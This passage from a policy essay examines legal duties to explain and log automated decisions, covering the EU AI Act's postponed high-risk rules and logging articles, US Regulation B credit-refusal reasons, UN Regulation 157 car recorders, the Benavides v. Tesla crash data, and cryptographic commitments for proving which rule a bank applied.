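It is less clear when Article 86 takes practical effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the Act's rules on high-risk systems, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules for systems such as credit assessment will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The postponement doesn't mention Article 86, which is in a different chapter and so has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed rules include those that define which systems are high-risk, so a bank could argue that the right doesn't yet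 cover any system.

Under the amended Act, the rules for high-risk systems apply to a system already in use before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, but a private bank that installed its network in 2026 and left the design alone might never have to give an explanation under Article 86.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

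American lenders had to explain refusals long before they used neural networks. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, require a lender to give a refused applicant its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them, usually within 30 days of receiving her application. The lender can't just say that her score was too low or that she didn't meet its internal standards. It must also keep her application, the information it used and the reasons it gave, generally for 25 months.

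The lender has to give the principal reasons, which may not be obvious with a scoring system. The official commentary on Regulation B allows the lender to choose the factors on which the applicant did worst compared with either people who only just passed or all applicants. In the loan example, the two comparisons could produce different reasons.

| Comparison group | Average income | Average debt | How she compares | Principal reason |
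|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who only just passed | 60,000 | 38,000 | Income 10,000 lower, debt 3,000 lower | Income too low |
| All applicants | 55,000 | 20,000 | Income 5,000 lower, debt 15,000 higher | Debt too high |

Both reasons are accurate, since either a higher income or a smaller debt would have got her the loan. But the lender doesn't have to add that she was 5,000 short. The explanation the EU's court had in mind would be more useful if she wanted to apply again.

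The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2022), a federal agency that enforces these rules, confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons "even if the creditor is relying on credit models using complex algorithms". It said a lender breaks the law if it can't give accurate reasons because it doesn't understand its own model. CFPB (2023) concluded that lenders using AI can't simply tick a reason on the agency's sample form if it isn't the real one.

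Neither document is still in force as guidance. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both among dozens that the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. A summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault indicates that the agency wanted to reissue guidance, even if it was lawful, only when necessary to reduce the burden on companies.

The withdrawal didn't change the Act or Regulation B, which contain no exception for complicated models. A lender that uses a neural network must still give the applicant specific and accurate reasons. But the agency no longer has an official statement that ignorance of the model is no defence, so a lender may find it easier to argue that it is one, and an applicant may have to rely more on the courts.

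### The AI Act's documents and logs

The AI Act also requires companies to keep records of high-risk systems. It divides the work between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into use, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds a network for its own use is both provider and deployer.

| Article | Who | What | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Provider | Technical documentation of the system's design, data and testing | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into use (under Article 18) |
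| 12 | Provider | A system that can record events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 13 | Provider | Instructions that help deployers interpret the output and, where relevant, the logs | No separate period |
| 19 | Provider | Automatic logs under its control | At least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Automatic logs under its control | At least six months |

All five articles are among the postponed rules and apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Other laws can change how long companies keep the logs, and banks have to keep theirs with the records that financial law requires. If no other rule applies, a bank that refuses an applicant may have lawfully deleted the log by the time she complains eight months later.

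The technical documentation comes closest to recording the knowledge that Naur thought programmers have but documents leave out. It has to describe the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the system is meant to optimise. For the bank's network, it should explain why the designers used income and debt, and where they got the past decisions they trained it on. It wouldn't describe what any hidden unit does unless the designers knew and thought it relevant.

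The amended AI Act lets small mid-cap companies give less detail by using a simplified form previously available only to small and medium-sized companies. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) describes small mid-caps as companies with fewer than 750 employees and an annual turnover of up to 150 million euros.

### Which events go into a log

Article 12 requires logs to cover events that help people notice risks or substantial changes to the system, monitor it after its release, and oversee its operation. It lists specific items only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Those systems must record when each use started and ended, the database they searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who checked the result.

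Even this list omits images that produced no match. The log has to contain the image that led a system to mistake a passer-by for a wanted person, but the Act doesn't require anyone to keep the image if the system fails to recognise the wanted person. It may then be impossible to find out why the system missed him.

Two draft standards are meant to fill in the details. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an international draft, lists triggers for logging, such as software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, users' requests and their outcomes, and signs that a model's performance is drifting. A European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), builds on it and groups events by the purpose of recording them, such as analysing dangerous situations or helping deployers monitor a system. If the EU formally adopts the European standard, companies that follow it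 can presume they meet the legal requirements it covers.

Adam Leon Smith reported in *Two standards, one architecture* (June 2026) that neither standard was final. The European edition of the international standard is listed for publication on 14 June 2027, which would leave companies less than six months before the first deadline.

ISO/IEC acknowledge that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running", and the European draft has a section on continually reassessing which events to log. Reassessing lets a company improve its records after a failure, but it can't recover what the log left out when the failure happened.

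### The recorder in an automated car

A rule for cars takes the opposite approach and fixes the list. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that can keep a car in its lane without the driver constantly watching the road. Each car with such a system needs a recorder that stores an entry whenever one of these things happens:

- the system switches on or off
- the system asks the driver to take over
- the system reduces or suppresses the driver's input
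- an emergency manoeuvre begins or ends
- the car detects a collision
- the system starts a manoeuvre to bring the car to a safe stop
- the system or the car has a severe failure

Each entry gives the event, the reason for it where there is one, and the date and time. For example, an entry shows whether the driver pressed the off switch or took control by turning the wheel. It must also be possible to tell which version of the software was running. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. The regulation leaves storage capacity to national and regional law, but a note suggests room for 2,500 entries, or about six months of use.

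Because the list is fixed, investigators know what they will find regardless of who made the car. The entries mostly show who was in control at a given moment, which matters for assigning blame. But they don't include what the cameras captured or how the software classified it. If a car braked because its software misclassified a shadow as a pedestrian, the record could show an emergency manoeuvre at 14:03:07 but nothing about the shadow.

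### Why most internal values go unrecorded

These rules mostly cover events that people can describe without looking inside the system, such as a refusal, an error or a request to take over. The standards body VDE notes that the European draft distinguishes changes in internal factors from changes in a system's users or environment. Its examples of internal factors are sensor values, performance and data. They don't include the values a network computes on the way to its output. A company can log those values too, but the rules don't generally require it.

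This would matter less if the law made companies keep what they need to recompute the missing values. The American rule helps by making lenders keep applications, but it doesn't require them to keep the program. The records under Regulation 157 identify the software but don't preserve the sensor data, so engineers can't use them to replay what the car did.

Article 12 of the AI Act doesn't guarantee that a log will contain the full input or the exact version of the network. A log that helps people notice risks might contain both, or only the fact that the network refused someone. A better rule might require companies to keep enough information to reconstruct a decision for as long as someone can challenge it. That would cover far more transient states than any list of internal values.

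### Benavides v. Tesla

A lawsuit over a fatal crash shows that a fuller record can matter a great deal, and that information can be recorded and still not be available. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and was reaching for it when the car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the parked vehicle.

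Within minutes, the car had combined data from its cameras and computers into a single file, sent the file to Tesla and deleted its own copy. Benavides's family and Angulo sued and asked for the crash data, but Tesla told them it didn't have the file. Their experts later examined a copy of the memory from the car's Autopilot computer. Deleting a file usually removes only the computer's record of where the file is, and the contents can survive until something overwrites them. The experts found evidence of the file and its upload, and Tesla then located the data on its own servers.

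In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for the crash and McGee 67 per cent. It ordered the company to pay about 243 million dollars, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla blamed McGee, who had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. The plaintiffs used the recovered data to argue about what Autopilot had detected and why it hadn't warned him.

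Regulation 157 didn't apply, because Autopilot requires the driver to keep watching the road and the United States doesn't use the UN's rules. But a recorder that met only its requirements would have left much of this dispute unresolved, because it could have shown that Autopilot was on and which software it was running, but not whether the software had detected the parked vehicle. The file was more informative because Tesla's engineers had chosen to save more data than the regulation would have required.

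The jury had the data because the plaintiffs could pay experts and a court let them examine the car's computer. A refused loan applicant is unlikely to have the money for experts or a court's permission to examine the bank's system. The AI Act gives authorities access to a provider's logs, but it doesn't give the applicant a general right to see them. She can ask for her personal data under the GDPR, but if the bank wrongly believes it has deleted the log, she may have no way to find out that it still exists.

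### What it costs to record more

Most of these records cost little to store. The refused applicant's income, debt and decision take a few dozen bytes, and the bank needs only one copy of each version of its program. Storage would be very expensive only for something like a language model's activations. ISO/IEC also warn that logging makes a system more complex and can slow it down.

Privacy is a harder problem because the most useful records often contain personal data. A log that lets engineers rerun every loan decision contains every applicant's income and debts, and video from a car shows the people it passed. The GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. Anyone who wants to keep records for longer therefore has to explain what they are for. Investigating complaints is a good reason to keep a loan application while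 the applicant can still complain, but a weaker reason to keep it for decades.

Explaining a decision to one person may also require other people's data. The Vienna expert's list of scores would have let CK check whether the company had treated her like everyone else, but it could have shown her other people's credit ratings. Even without names, the list might have identified them if it included their ages and addresses.

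The Court of Justice ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal protected data or a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person can see. The Court also ruled that member states can't decide the matter in advance, as Austrian law had done by generally denying access where it would reveal a trade secret.

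This is a reasonable compromise, since the bank can't use secrecy to avoid scrutiny and its competitors don't learn its formula. But the applicant depends on officials who may have little time and less expertise than the bank. The officials may have to trust that the formula the bank gave them is the one it used.

### Proving which rule the bank applied

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to check this without publishing the formula. It argues that disclosing a program's source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding its owner to account. A reader may not be able to tell from the code how the program will behave, and can't tell whether the owner ran that code. Disclosure can also help people cheat, for example by revealing which tax returns the authorities are likely to audit.

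Their proposal relies on cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. Before it considers any applications, the bank computes

commitment = hash(rule, random number)

and publishes the result. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, and in practice nobody can find two texts that produce the same string. The bank therefore can't change the rule later without someone noticing. If an applicant takes it to court, it can show the judge the rule and the random number, and the judge can compute the hash again to see whether it matches.

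The random number keeps the rule secret until then. Without it, a competitor could guess that the rule was "refuse if the margin is below some limit", try every limit from 1 to 100,000, and look for a match. A computer could do that in less than a second. With a random number of 256 binary digits, the competitor would have to try up to about 10⁷⁷ numbers for each limit.

The bank can also commit to the applicant's data and provide a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, the statement is that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, leads to a refusal. The applicant can check the proof without learning the limit of 20,000. The bank needs the margin of 15,000 to construct the proof, but it doesn't have to reveal the margin or keep it afterwards. The proof is therefore evidence that the computer calculated a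 transient state correctly, even after that state has disappeared.

Commitments work for random choices too. In 2011 the US government had to cancel the results of its annual visa lottery because a programming error had picked about 90 per cent of the winners from the first two days of applications. Kroll and colleagues discuss how officials could prove that such a lottery was fair. Suppose they commit to a secret digit, 7, and a public draw then produces a 5. The two add up to 12, and the last digit, 2, becomes the seed (a real one would be much longer), which anyone could use to repeat the lottery exactly. The officials couldn't have chosen 7 to favour anyone, because they didn't know what the public draw would be.

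These methods prove only that the bank followed its own rule, and most applicants want to know more than that. The proof would still be valid if the rule discriminated against people born abroad, or if a clerk had typed 35,000 instead of 3,500 before the bank committed to the data. Kroll and colleagues accept that someone with authority still has to examine the rule, and suggest designing systems so that people can prove further properties, such as that a rule ignores birthplace.

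Proving a decision with a zero-knowledge proof also takes much more computing than making the decision. The extra computing hardly matters when the decision is one subtraction and one comparison. For a language model with 13 billion parameters, Sun, Li and Zhang reported in 2024 that they could prove a single pass through the network in under 15 minutes. Waiting that long might be acceptable for a loan decision, but not for every word of a conversation.

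### Tracing a decision back to people

In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), Kroll asks for records that explain why a system behaves as it does, including how people built it and for what purpose. A commitment can prove that the limit was 20,000 on the day the bank refused the applicant. A traceable system would also record who chose 20,000, what evidence they had, who approved it and when it was last reviewed.

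Many of the tools for this are ordinary. Version control, which programmers use to store every change to their code, can show who changed the limit from 15,000 to 20,000 and what reason they gave. Test reports can show what the bank knew about the network's mistakes when it started using the network. Logs connect a particular refusal to the version that produced it. Kroll points out that practitioners still lack tools for some of what traceability requires, particularly for connecting these technical records to the purposes that the people in charge are supposed to serve.

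The AI Act's documentation and logs partly overlap, but a company could keep both without connecting them. If the log doesn't identify the version of the network, an auditor can't tell which documentation applies to the refused applicant. Even with the right documentation, she can trace the decision to a numerical limit but can't tell why that limit was chosen unless the documentation gives the reason.

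### Seeing a system and understanding it

Ananny and Crawford argue in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) that people expect too much from transparency. One of the ten limitations they list is that seeing inside a system isn't enough to understand it, and people may also need to try it out and observe its effects. A company can also hide something important by releasing so much material that nobody finds it. Because systems keep changing, a disclosure may also be out of date.

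They also doubt that the inside of the program is always the right place to look. A credit network's effects depend on the people who collected its data, the managers who chose its purpose and the officers who act on its scores, and someone who looked only at the weights would miss all of them. Transparency may also achieve nothing if the people who learn about a problem have no power to make the company fix it.

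Much of this is right, and the best of these rules already take it into account. The Court of Justice rejected complex formulas and step-by-step descriptions because CK couldn't have used them. Traceability extends the record to include the managers and the data. A file alone wasn't enough for Tesla's critics, who also needed a court.

Detailed records are useful even though most people can't read them. An applicant needs a short explanation, and someone else needs to be able to check that it is true. Dun & Bradstreet's statement that it had weighted CK's data equally was short and easy to understand, but a court would need the profile the company actually used to find out whether the statement was true.
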